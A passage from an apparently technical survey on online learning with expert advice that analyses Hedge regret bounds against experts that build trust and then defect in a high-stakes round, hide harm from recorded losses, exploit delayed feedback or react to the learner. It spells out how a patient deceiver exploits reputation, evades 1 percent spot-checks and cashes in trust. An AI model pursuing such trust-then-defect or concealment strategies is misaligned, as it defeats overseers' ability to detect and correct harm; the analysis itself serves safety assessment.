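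This liar exploits a learner that reacts too strongly to each round. The term ηT/8 in the Hedge bound measures that overreaction. With ε = 1/2 (a learning rate of 0.69), it allows about 867 points of regret in 10,000 rounds. If the designer tunes η to the length of the game (0.024 for two experts), the two-weight strategy adds about 5 points of regret, and no strategy can add more than 59.

Etesami and colleagues compute the best reacting strategy by working backwards from the last round. The number of cases stays manageable because the liar's weight depends only on how many more mistakes it has made than the honest expert. In their simulations, the reacting liar did more damage than liars with fixed plans, and the gap widened as the game got longer. They also simulated four equally accurate honest experts against one liar. The results were close to those for one honest expert with the combined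 weight of the four.

Bayraktar and colleagues then use a shrinking learning rate, √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t, and prove that the learner's average loss returns to 1 − μ. In 10,000 rounds, even a reacting liar can add at most 118 points to the honest expert's 1,000.

The effect of a shrinking rate depends on how the learner computes its weights. The textbook theorem in their proof applies to a learner that recalculates every weight from the experts' total losses at the current rate, so all past rounds count equally. The update rule they print multiplies the previous weight by a factor set by the current rate, so early rounds, when the rate was high, count for more throughout the game. Against the printed rule, an expert that follows the earlier plan of 8,100 truthful rounds and then lies keeps its lead almost to the end. All but a few of its 1,900 lies add nearly 1 each to the learner's loss,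 and the total comes close to the ceiling of 0.19 per round. A designer who lets η fall over time should therefore recalculate the weights from total losses.

In all these results, a lie adds at most 1 to the learner's loss, so a liar has to lie often to do harm, and frequent lies lower its weight. If one lie can cause an enormous loss, the liar no longer needs to lie often. In the same model, an expert that has told the truth in every round so far reaches a weight of 0.999 once the honest expert has made ten mistakes, which takes about 100 rounds. It could then wait for a round in which a single lie adds 1,000,000 to the learner's loss. Its truthful rounds would have reduced that loss by less than 10.

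### Why an opponent gives good advice

Economists studied this kind of patience long before machine learning researchers did. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can demonstrate reliability only by acting reliably. A person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it is then advantageous to "cash in" on that reputation. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) explains that in such models, an adviser with opposed interests sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

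A lie does damage now but reduces the expert's influence later. In the running example, suppose the defecting expert wants to do as much damage as possible and considers telling a lie that causes a loss of 1 in an ordinary round while its weight is 0.1. The expected damage in that round is 0.1, but the lie also lowers the expert's weight to about 0.096, which reduces the expected damage in round 5,001 by about 3,800. The expert should therefore give the best advice it can until the high-stakes round. Good behaviour before that round is no evidence of good intentions, because a hostile expert would behave the same way.

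*Starting small to communicate*, by Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), shows how stakes affect this choice. In their model, the person with the hidden bias receives advice and makes the decisions, but the incentive is the same. A biased decision-maker may act against its own preferences early on to keep receiving good information for bigger decisions later. In the last period it has no reason to hold back, so it follows its bias with certainty. When the possible bias is large, the best arrangement for both sides is to start with small stakes and raise them.

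The stakes rise just fast enough to leave the biased party indifferent between revealing itself now and waiting. Under this condition, with three periods and a bias of 1 (as large as the gap between the two possible states of the world), each period's stakes are four times those of the one before, so the periods carry about 5, 19 and 76 percent of the total. If the stakes rose faster, the biased party would always wait. In the running example they rise by a factor of a million in a single round, so a defecting expert has no reason to reveal itself in an ordinary round.

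Ordinary mistakes make dishonesty harder to detect. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information. They find that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", because an observer cannot tell whether a wrong statement was a lie or an honest error. The liar with two weights can also pass off its lies as honest errors.

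Taking the adviser's motives into account gives the listeners in these economic models one advantage over Hedge. In the final period of Morris's model, a good adviser reports its information truthfully and a bad one always claims that the state is 1. Suppose the listener is 90 percent sure that the adviser is good, and the adviser's information is right 90 percent of the time. After hearing "1", the listener puts the probability of that state at 0.83, compared with 0.90 if the listener fully trusted the adviser. Hedge makes no such correction because it calculates weights only from past losses, not from the size of the coming stakes or the expert's likely motives.

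### What 5,000 clean rounds prove

A designer might still argue that 5,000 rounds without a catastrophe are good evidence of safety. Suppose an expert fails with the same probability p in every round, independently of the other rounds. The chance of 5,000 clean rounds is then (1 − p)^5,000. This falls to 5 percent at p = 0.0006, so the record puts the failure rate below about 0.06 percent with 95 percent confidence. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean rounds.)

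Even on these favourable assumptions, the record is weak evidence about the risk of a 1,000,000 loss. An expert with a failure rate of 0.06 percent would fail about three times in the next 5,000 rounds, and a learner that always followed it would lose an average of 600 per round. To reduce the average loss to 0.011 per round, the level of the original regret bound, the designer would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Showing that with the same confidence would take roughly 280 million rounds without a failure.

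The assumption of a constant failure rate also rules out the expert the designer is worried about. A defecting expert has a failure rate of zero in the first 5,000 rounds and 100 percent in the next round. Over those 5,000 rounds, it is as certain to produce a clean record as a perfectly safe expert, so the record cannot change the odds that an expert is one rather than the other.

A clean record does change the odds between a defecting expert and a careless one. Suppose that before the first round the designer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an expert is safe, a 49 percent chance that it is careless and fails in one round in 1,000, and a 1 percent chance that it will defect in round 5,001. A careless expert has a 0.7 percent chance of getting through 5,000 rounds without failing. After 5,000 rounds without a failure, the probability that the expert is careless falls from 49 percent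 to 0.6 percent, and the probability that it will defect rises from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. If the expert has nearly all the weight by then, the expected loss in the next round is about 19,000.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If only one failure in five is detected, the same 5,000 rounds establish only that the true failure rate is below 0.3 percent. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) analyze a seller's public trust score that counts only detected lies. If one lie in five is detected, a seller that lies about its defective goods half the time would settle at a score of 0.83, although its true honesty rate is 0.5.

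### Forgetting, mixing and caps

An expert's defection causes more loss when the expert holds more weight. A designer can keep weights from growing too large by discounting old rounds, giving every expert a minimum weight, or capping the weight of any one expert.

Forgetting multiplies each expert's accumulated loss by a factor slightly below 1 before adding the new round's loss. With a factor of 0.99, losses from more than a few hundred rounds ago hardly count, and a steady advantage of 0.05 per round never produces a lead of more than 5. Uniform mixing takes, for example, 90 percent of each Hedge weight and divides the remaining 10 percent equally among all the experts. With a cap of 0.2, the learner follows no expert more than one time in five and shares any excess weight among the others.

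The table gives the expected loss from a defection in round 5,001, for an expert that had lost 0.05 per round and for one that had lost 0.15, while the other nine lost 0.1. The last column gives how much more the learner loses over 10,000 rounds than the best expert, when that expert loses 0.05 per round and never defects.

| Rule | Cost if the defector was the best expert | Cost if it was the worst | Extra loss with no defection |
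|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hedge | 999,800 | 2.4 | 54 |
| Forgetting, factor 0.999 | 484,000 | 13,000 | 280 |
| Forgetting, factor 0.99 | 121,000 | 82,000 | 440 |
| 10 percent uniform mixing | 910,000 | 10,000 | 93 |
| Cap of 0.2 | 200,000 | 2.4 | 400 |
| Equal weights throughout | 100,000 | 100,000 | 450 |

Forgetting reduces the harm from trusting a good expert too much, but it also removes much of the protection against bad ones. Even the catastrophe fades from the record. With a factor of 0.99, the recorded loss of 1,000,000 shrinks to about 6 after 1,200 rounds, and the defecting expert's weight is back to almost 0.1. If that expert can defect again, the learner is nearly as exposed as before.

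An expert may gain nothing from repeatedly building up trust and exploiting it, even when its score has a shorter memory. Arcaklioglu and Eksin study a seller with such a score and find that, when the score adjusts slowly, no policy earns more than holding it at one well-chosen level. This result depends on conditions staying the same over time. In their simulations, the seller does gain from cycles when demand is seasonal, because it can build up its score in quiet periods and exploit it in busy ones. A single round with a million times the usual stakes gives an expert the same opportunity in a far more extreme form.

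Uniform mixing helps least here. It hardly reduces the weight of a trusted expert, and it guarantees every expert a weight of at least 0.01, even one that has already caused a catastrophe. At that minimum weight, each further opportunity the expert has to defect carries an expected loss of 10,000. Mixing is useful for a different problem, in which a previously bad expert may become the best one.

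The cap is the best of these repairs because it limits the damage directly and still lets the learner abandon bad experts. However, it lets the learner follow the best expert in only one round out of five. The cap also cannot go below 1/N, so it does not remove the expected loss of B/N, or 100,000, that an adversary can force on any learner with ten experts. An expert that had only matched the others would have a weight of 0.1 under every rule in the table, so its defection would always cause an expected loss of 100,000.

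More experts would allow a lower cap. With equal weights and only one defector, the designer would need about 9,300 experts to bring the expected loss down to 107. If a tenth of them shared a fault and defected in the same round, the expected loss would be back at 100,000.

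## Check whether recorded losses match the real ones

Every calculation so far assumes that the learner observes the true loss from each expert's advice. The malicious expert that Bayraktar and colleagues study lies in its advice, for example, but the learner sees the loss from every lie at the end of the round. In practice, feedback comes from tests, reviewers or sensors, and a deceptive expert may be able to fool them or do damage in places they don't monitor.

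The true loss is the loss that occurred, and the recorded loss is the one the learner sees. A regret bound holds for recorded losses, because the algorithm uses only those. Suppose the best expert in the running example defects in round 5,001, when its weight is 0.9998, and the learner records the expert's usual loss of 0.05 instead of the true loss of 1,000,000. The recorded regret is still at most 107, but the expert keeps its weight and can defect again at the next opportunity.

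### A budget for hidden harm

No learner can do well if the recorded losses are unrelated to the true ones, so the theorems limit the difference between them. *Online Learning with Nasty Experts* (Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, 2025) gives each expert a true loss and a recorded loss between 0 and 1 in every round. The learner suffers the true losses but sees only the recorded ones. For each expert, the differences between the two add up to at most C, the corruption budget, over the whole game. Corruption within this budget can hide harm an expert caused or record harm it did not cause. The paper also assumes that at least one expert has no true loss, so the learner's regret equals its total true loss.

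Even a learner that knows C must lose an amount of order C log N. Here is the argument with eight experts and C = 100:

1. In rounds 1 to 100, all eight have a recorded loss of 0, but four of them, chosen at random, truly lose 1 per round. The learner cannot tell which, so it loses at least 50 on average.
2. From round 101, the records show those four experts' losses correctly. Two of the other four now start losing 1 per round in secret, which costs the learner another 50.
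3. In rounds 201 to 300, one of the last two does the same, for 50 more.

The learner has lost at least 150, although one expert lost nothing and no expert hid more than 100 of its losses. Doubling the number of experts allows one more stage.

If the learner knows C, a simple elimination method comes close to this limit. It picks at random among the remaining experts and permanently drops any expert whose recorded losses exceed C. It never drops the perfect expert, because false records can add at most C to that expert's total. Papagiannis and colleagues prove that the method's true loss is at most (2C + 1) ln N + 2C, or about 663 with ten experts and C = 100.

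### Hidden harm costs most when the expert's weight is high

The learner's loss from hidden harm, like its loss from an open defection, depends on the expert's weight at the time. *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts* (Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that the hidden part of the learner's loss is at most C times the sum of the experts' peak weights. With ten experts, that sum is at most 10, so if C = 100, hidden harm adds at most 1,000 to the regret and raises the Hedge bound from 107 to 1,107.

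With many experts the sum of peak weights can be much larger, because different experts can hold most of the weight at different times. Papagiannis and colleagues build an example against Hedge (exponential weights) with a constant learning rate:

1. For the first C rounds, the records blame the perfect expert for a loss of 1 per round. Its weight falls far below the others'.
2. All the other experts then truly lose 1 per round for a short time, but the records hide one expert's losses. That expert soon has about half the weight.
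3. It goes on losing 1 per round, unrecorded, until it has used up its budget.
4. The records now show its losses correctly, its weight collapses, and another expert takes its turn.

(The printed proof leaves out the collapse in step 4. Without it, the earlier deceivers would keep sharing the weight, and each turn would do less damage.)

The turns continue until the other experts' recorded losses reach those falsely recorded for the perfect expert. By then the learner has lost an amount of order ηC² / ln N. The theorem requires at least C experts, so it does not apply to ten experts with C = 100. For C = N = 100 and η = 1, the bounds without their constants are about 460 for elimination and 2,170 for Hedge. With the constants included, elimination loses at most about 1,130 and Hedge at least about 1,000, so the bounds don't show which loses less. For C = N = 1,000, elimination loses at most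 about 15,800 and Hedge at least about 71,000.

Hedge can also reach order C log N if its learning rate is 1/C, because false records then change the weights more slowly. But the designer has to know C to set this rate, and an expert's ability to hide harm is hard to measure from outside.

Sima and colleagues solve this by restarting. Their method starts with a guess of 1 for C and sets the learning rate to 1 divided by the guess. It tracks the smallest total recorded loss of any expert, which can never exceed C because the perfect expert's total cannot. Whenever this total reaches twice the current guess, the method restarts with the total as its new guess and resets all the weights to 1/N. With C = 100, there are at most six restarts. The true loss is of order C log C log N, and Sima and colleagues suspect that the extra log C comes from their proof rather than the method.

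Restarting has the same weakness as forgetting, because even an expert with a recorded loss of 1,000,000 gets a weight of 0.1 again at the next restart.

Adjusting the learning rate smoothly would avoid restarts, but Sima and colleagues prove it does not close the gap. For any schedule based on recorded losses, and any power β between 1 and 3/2, the true loss in some cases is at least of order C^β. This is worse than C log N when the number of experts and C grow together. The theorem is stated for every adaptive schedule, but the proof covers only learners that multiply their previous weights, not those that recalculate weights from total losses.

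In their simulation of this construction, with 16 to 4,096 experts and 20,000 rounds, doubling C roughly doubled the restart method's loss and multiplied the loss of a standard self-adjusting version of Hedge by about 2.7.

The best expert does not have to be perfect. If its true loss is 500, C is 100 and the learner knows both numbers, the formula for ten experts gives a regret of about 600 before constant factors.

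### One budget for all the experts

Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, use a stricter budget. They take the largest difference between any expert's true and recorded loss in each round, and assume these differences sum to at most C over all rounds. False records can then change the learner's total loss and the best expert's total loss by at most C each. The true regret is therefore at most the recorded regret plus 2C, whatever weights the learner uses. With C = 100, the Hedge bound rises from 107 to 307.

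The two kinds of budget are the same when only one expert is deceptive. But if ten experts each hide 100 units of loss in different rounds, the shared budget has to be 1,000, and the bound becomes 2,107. An assessor who estimates how much one expert could hide can use that estimate as the shared budget only if the other experts are honest.

Amir and colleagues also assume that the true losses come from a fixed distribution in which the best expert leads by an average of Δ per round. Hedge with a shrinking learning rate then has regret of order (ln N)/Δ + C, even if Δ and C are unknown. The weights must again be recalculated from total losses, because multiplying the previous weights instead can lead to regret of order C/Δ. With Δ = 0.05 and C = 100, these figures are about 146 and 2,000, ignoring constant factors.

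### Feedback that arrives late

Accurate records can still arrive too late. Suppose the feedback on each round arrives τ (tau) rounds late. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes running τ + 1 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn. The copies' regrets add up, so the Hedge bound grows by a factor of √(τ + 1). A delay of 100 rounds raises it from 107 to about 1,078. When the losses come from a fixed distribution, delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

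Delays may also vary from round to round. *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* (Quanrud and Khashabi, 2015) shows that standard algorithms can use each piece of feedback when it arrives, with regret of order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) gets the same rate without knowing the delays or the number of rounds in advance. Earlier work proves that no method can improve on this rate in general.

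A bound based on total delay hardly changes if a single discovery is late. If all feedback is immediate except for round 5,001, whose result arrives in round 10,000, the square root of the sum of the number of rounds and the total delay rises only from 100 to 122. Ryabchenko and colleagues can improve the bound further by leaving out rounds with very long delays, each of which then adds about 1 to the bound when losses are at most 1. In the running example, this would leave out the round with the loss of 1,000,000.

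Until the feedback arrives, the expert keeps its weight and can go on doing harm. Suppose each harmful act causes a loss of 1,000 and the expert can repeat it every round. With immediate feedback, Hedge abandons the expert after one act, even if the expert had a lead of 250. With a delay of 100 rounds, the expert can act 101 times, for a total loss of about 101,000. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls the unseen losses a "hidden debt". The latency term in the low-stakes argument accounts for the same risk of harm during the delay.

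One paper studies a learner that starts with a trusted baseline policy and relies more on its own choices only when the recorded losses show that the baseline is worse. Missing feedback can make the learner switch at the wrong time, so the algorithm requires stronger evidence when delays are long. Its regret against the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the total delay. But the theorem requires a baseline that takes every available action with some minimum probability, so, as with uniform mixing, the baseline always has some chance of taking a catastrophic action when one is available.

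Delay also makes false records more influential, because the learner has fewer observations to compare them with. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) analyzes both problems together for a learner that sees only which of two options someone preferred. The regret bound adds separate terms for corruption and delay, although Oh describes their combined effect as multiplicative.

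### When worse outcomes take longer to appear

Most of these bounds allow arbitrary delays but assume the delays don't depend on how bad the outcome was. In a clinical trial, though, some side effects take longer to appear than others. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* that when delays depend on the outcome, the feedback seen so far is biased and can make the best option look worse than another.

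In their results, the regret bound depends heavily on why feedback goes missing. If it goes missing at random and only a quarter ever arrives, the bound is about four times the usual one. But if whether it goes missing may depend on the outcome, the learner has to wait until nearly all the feedback has arrived. For options whose average results differ by at least 0.05, the bound depends on how long 98.75 percent of the feedback takes to arrive, so it is infinite if 2 percent never arrives.

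A known link between harm and delay can help the learner. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (2024) and *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) study delays proportional to the loss, so a result still missing after a long wait must be bad. When the learner can test each option separately, the extra regret depends only on the best option's expected delay. When the options share features and the learner cannot test them independently, the second paper proves that the extra regret can be as large as the longest delay, even if the best option has no delay.

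A learner can also penalize experts for missing feedback. The learner in *Nonstochastic Bandits and Experts with Arm-Dependent Delays* (van der Hoeven and Cesa-Bianchi, 2021) increases each expert's recorded losses according to how many of its results are outstanding. With 100 results outstanding and a learning rate of 0.002, a loss of 0.6 counts as about 1.08. But the penalty multiplies the recorded loss, so an expert whose recorded losses are zero gets no penalty, however many of its results are outstanding. The paper's theorem also assumes that all losses and delays are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an expert that chooses what to delay as it goes along.

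### What an assessor must establish about the feedback

Before applying a regret bound, an assessor must know who or what produces the recorded losses and whether an expert can influence them. If an expert can, the assessor needs a limit on how much harm each expert could hide, and on how much several could hide by taking turns. A record that shows no harm can't establish these limits, because successful concealment would produce the same record.

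Independent checks can supply part of the evidence that recorded losses match the real ones. Suppose reviewers recheck a random 1 percent of rounds and always find the true loss. They have a 63 percent chance of catching an expert that hides a loss of size 1 in each of 100 rounds, but only a 1 percent chance of catching one that hides a single catastrophic act. For the second expert, the assessor needs evidence that a catastrophic act could not go unnoticed.

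The assessor also needs to know the longest possible time between an act and its discovery, and the most harm an expert could do in that time. The average delay is not enough if the worst outcomes take the longest to appear. Feedback that never arrives counts as hidden harm.

Even with good answers to these questions, the regret bounds in this section do not cover a catastrophic loss, because they assume bounded losses, usually of at most 1 per round. If one hidden act can cause a loss of 1,000,000, the budget C must be at least that large. The 2C that Amir and colleagues add to the regret is then at least 2,000,000, about twice the learner's maximum possible loss in the running example.

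## Check whether the experts react to the learner

Even with small losses and accurate records, a regret bound can lose its meaning if the learner's choices affect later rounds. De Farias and Megiddo (2004) contrast a driver with an airline in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*. A driver who takes a different route to work has almost no effect on future traffic. An airline that changes its prices can affect what its competitors charge, so the market it observes depends partly on its own past prices.

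The driver faces an oblivious adversary, and the airline faces an adaptive one. Arora and colleagues, who proposed policy regret in 2012, write the loss in round t as f_t(x₁, …, x_t), where x₁ to x_t are the learner's choices through that round. If the adversary is oblivious, the loss depends only on x_t. The adaptive case covers an expert that behaves differently once it has more weight and an expert whose actions change later conditions for everyone.

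### A comparison with a history that could not happen

For a given expert y, ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with the sum over all rounds of

f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y),

where X₁ to X_{t−1} are the choices the learner actually made. Only the current choice changes. As Arora and colleagues point out, this is the loss of a learner that secretly follows y while the adversary keeps reacting to the original choices. No learner could ever be in that position.

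The bounds for Hedge and Exp3 still hold when the experts react to the learner, because their proofs use only the losses the experts had in the history that occurred. But a learner can now keep its regret low by raising every expert's losses. Suppose one action always leads the adversary to give all the experts a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action loses 1 in every round after the first, but so does every expert, so its regret stays constant.

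Policy regret instead compares the learner's total loss with the sum of f_t(y, …, y), which is what the learner would have lost if it had followed y from the start and the world had reacted to those choices.

The two measures are equal against an oblivious adversary, and for any single expert whose losses do not depend on the learner's earlier choices. The honest expert that competed with a dishonest expert that tracked the weights met this second condition, so ordinary regret was a fair measure there.

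### One choice that spoils every later round

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep its policy regret growing more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. Their proof is short. Here it is, retold with ten experts and a stolen credential, such as a password that gives lasting access to the system:

1. One of the experts takes the credential if the learner follows it in round 1. The other nine are harmless, and nobody loses anything in that round.
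2. If the expert gets the credential, it sabotages every later round, and all ten experts lose 1 each time. If it does not, no expert ever loses anything.
3. Let p be the probability that the learner follows this expert in round 1. The learner's expected total loss is p(T − 1).
4. Had the learner followed any of the other nine from the start, it would have lost nothing. Its policy regret is therefore p(T − 1).
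5. Once round 1 is over, all ten experts have the same loss in every round. The ordinary regret is zero.

With p = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the policy regret is about 1,000. A better algorithm cannot avoid this, because the learner has no information before its first choice. The adversary can give the harmful role to whichever expert the learner is most likely to follow first, so p is at least 1/N. A learner that always starts with the same expert has p = 1 and loses 9,999.

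An expert's good record makes the result worse. Suppose the best expert in the running example takes the credential in round 5,001, when its weight is 0.9998, and all ten experts then lose 1 in each of the remaining 4,999 rounds. The learner lost about 304 in the first 5,000 rounds, so its expected total is about 5,300.

| Measure | Comparison | Loss of the comparison | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
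| Ordinary regret | The defecting expert, in the history the learner created | 5,250 | 54 |
| Policy regret | An ordinary expert, followed from the start | 1,000 | 4,300 |

The ordinary regret is well within the bound of 107. Hedge responds only to differences between the experts' losses, and there are none after round 5,001, so the defecting expert keeps 99.98 percent of the weight even though it caused the damage.

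A designer could include all later harm in the loss for round 5,001, as in Christiano's low-stakes condition. Regret then includes this harm, but a loss range of about 5,000 raises the Hedge bound to more than 500,000, far above the learner's maximum possible loss of 10,000.

Switching between experts can cause permanent losses even when each expert would have been safe to follow alone. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* gives an example with two experts, neither of which loses anything as long as the learner keeps playing its first action. After the learner plays 0, 0 and then 1, both experts lose 1 in every later round.

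### When low regret means giving up cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects, which here means refusing to cooperate. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use a version in which two cooperators earn 0.6 each and two defectors earn 0.2 each. If only one player defects, that player earns 1 and the other earns nothing. A player therefore earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does.

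Now the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in round 1 and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 10,000 rounds, the two simplest ways to play give these results. Since the numbers are earnings, regret here is what the better expert would have earned minus what the learner earned.

| Learner's play | Earnings | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
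| Always defect | 2,001 | 0 | 3,999 |

Ordinary regret counts each of the cooperator's 10,000 rounds as a missed chance to defect against a cooperating opponent, even though the opponent cooperated only because the learner did. Each round of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to ordinary regret, so a learner whose ordinary regret is at most 107 can cooperate in no more than about 535 rounds and earns less than 2,500.

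*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that against some adversaries with limited memory, such as tit for tat, any play that does well on ordinary regret must do badly on policy regret, and vice versa. Proving that a learner has low ordinary regret therefore doesn't bring a designer closer to proving low policy regret, and in some cases it rules low policy regret out.

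The conflict disappears when the other side is also a learner that changes gradually. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues consider two players who both use no-regret algorithms. They call such an algorithm stable if changing the opponent's last m actions has little effect on its choices, summed over the T rounds of the game. Hedge and Exp3 are both stable, with a total change of at most m√T. Each player's policy regret is then at most its ordinary regret plus a constant times m√T. With m = 10 and T = 10,000, the added term is 1,000 times the constant. A defecting expert is not stable in this sense, because it changes its behaviour completely in a single round.

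### Following each expert for a block of rounds

Policy regret can still grow more slowly than T if the adversary has bounded memory. Arora and colleagues say an adversary has memory m if the loss in a round depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. An oblivious adversary has m = 0, and a penalty for switching experts gives m = 1.

Their method takes any bandit algorithm and slows it down. The learner divides the game into blocks of τ rounds (τ is now a block length, not a delay). At the start of each block the algorithm picks an expert, and the learner follows that expert for the whole block. At the end, the algorithm receives the average loss of the block as if it were the loss of one round. If R(J) is a limit on the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds, and τ is greater than m, the policy regret is at most

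τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Each term has a simple source:

1. The algorithm makes only T/τ choices, so its regret in block averages is at most R(T/τ). Each block average stands for τ rounds, which gives τR(T/τ).
2. Ordinary regret compares the learner with an expert that takes over at the start of a block, after a history of other choices. Once m rounds of the block have passed, the adversary remembers only that expert, so the loss is the same as if the learner had followed it from the start. The first m rounds may differ by up to 1 each, which adds at most m per block, or Tm/τ in total.
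3. If the last block is incomplete, its rounds add at most τ.

Longer blocks reduce the second term, but they increase the first because the algorithm learns from fewer choices. For Exp3, the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. The table uses the earlier Exp3 bound for ten experts and 10,000 rounds.

| Memory m | Best block length τ | Limit on policy regret |
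|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3,160 |
| 10 | 44 | 6,820 |
| 30 | 90 | 9,860 |
| 100 | 203 | 14,800 |

The learner cannot lose more than 10,000, so the guarantee is trivial once the adversary remembers more than about 30 rounds. A designer who knows m, the number of rounds the adversary remembers, can improve the guarantee somewhat by ignoring the first m losses in every block, so that the reaction to the previous expert does not count for or against the new one.

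Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (2002), in *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory*, had already proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3) for a finite set of experts. They do not use the term policy regret, but they too were motivated by switching costs and the long-term effects of actions. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues report that later work proved a matching lower bound for bandit feedback, even when the only reaction is a switching cost. Better algorithms therefore cannot restore √T in general.

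The block method doesn't help if the harm never fades. In the credential example, the loss in the last round still depends on the first choice, so m is T − 1. The theorem requires blocks longer than m, so one block has to cover the whole game. The learner would pick one expert at random in round 1 and follow it for all 10,000 rounds.

### Short memories with lasting effects

An opponent that remembers only one round can still make a learner's first action have lasting effects. Liu and colleagues construct such an opponent, which starts by sending one of two signals. In round 2, it copies or reverses the learner's first action, depending on the signal. From round 3 onwards, it repeats its own previous action, so the learner's first action determines how the opponent plays for the rest of the game. The opponent can choose its signal based on the learner's probabilities so that the bad outcome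 has at least a 50% chance. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner loses at least 0.125 more per round than it could have, or about 1,250 over 10,000 rounds.

In the block method, m is how long the learner's choices affect the losses, so this opponent's m is almost T. An assessor who looked only at the opponent's own memory would have set m to 1. A software component with no internal memory can make the effects last just as long if it can write a note that it reads in the next round.

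Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of the past to fade exponentially. If the most recent L rounds are the same, a different earlier history may change the probability of any response only by a factor between 1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5 and L = 10, the probability can change by at most about 0.05 percent. They show that low regret is possible in principle under this condition and a limit on how fast the comparison strategy may change. However, their most general method needs a solver for a hard optimization problem.

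*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) limits the size of the reaction instead of its duration. The adversary may remember everything, but a different history may change an expert's expected loss in round t by at most ε_t. Over any stretch of rounds, the ε_t must sum to at most a constant times the square root of the stretch's length. With a constant of 1, the sum is at most 100 in the running example. Ordinary and policy regret can then differ by at most 100, because each round's comparison changes by at most ε_t. The stolen credential far exceeds this limit, since it raises an ordinary expert's loss from 0.1 to 1 in 4,999 rounds, a total of about 4,500, and the limit for that stretch is 71.

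Under stronger assumptions, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves a better rate, with policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers games played in episodes in which the players see only part of the situation. It assumes that the adversary responds to the learner's last m policies by a fixed, smooth rule, so a small change in policy causes only a small change in the adversary's behaviour. Arora extends the result to adversaries whose memory never ends but fades geometrically. An expert that behaves well until its weight passes 90 percent and then defects would break the smoothness condition, because a tiny change in weight at that threshold produces a completely different response.

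### Environments that allow recovery

Put another way, the learner must be able to recover from its mistakes. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) gives an example in which it cannot. The learner and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 if the choices differ and loses 1 if they match. The opponent plays at random for the first s rounds. If the learner's choices in those rounds matched a secret sequence, the opponent plays tails from then on, and a learner that plays heads wins every time. Otherwise the opponent keeps playing at random and the learner breaks even. If there are ten experts, each starting with a different sequence, and only one starts with the secret sequence, the learner has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right expert. It cannot tell from the first s rounds which expert to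 follow, and it gets no second attempt.

De Farias and Megiddo rule out such cases by assuming a flexible opponent. This means that if the learner follows an expert for long enough, the expert's average reward must settle at the same value whatever happened before. Their algorithm follows one expert at a time, in phases that get longer each time it returns to that expert. In phase i, it picks an expert at random with probability 1/i and otherwise picks the one with the best average so far. The average includes only rewards the learner received while following the expert, not estimates of what it would have received by following that expert in other rounds. Against a flexible opponent, the learner's long-run average matches what it would have been had it followed only the best expert. Against tit for tat, the learner can find that cooperating brings higher rewards.

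Long phases are necessary here because an expert's effect on its surroundings takes time to show. But they also give a harmful expert more consecutive rounds in control, and the random exploration keeps returning to every expert. The method is safe only if the flexibility assumption is true.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, state the requirement more generally. They call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still within reach after any finite sequence of actions. For reliable learning, they also require fast recovery. Suppose a learner acts badly for k rounds and then acts well. The total reward it loses, compared with acting well from the start, must grow more slowly than k. For any countable list of environments that allow fast recovery, they prove that a single policy reaches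 the best long-run average in every one. If recovery is slow, they can guarantee only that the learner's average repeatedly comes close to the best, and it may fall far below in between.

In one example of slow recovery, a safe action always earns 1. A second action earns nothing at first, but in some environments it earns 2 once the learner has repeated it more times in a row than it has ever taken the safe action. After 1,000 safe rounds, finding out whether the second action earns 2 takes more than 1,000 rounds without reward, which pulls the learner's average down to about one half. If the second action never earns anything, a learner that keeps testing it will keep falling back to that level. If the learner stops testing, it may permanently miss the higher reward.

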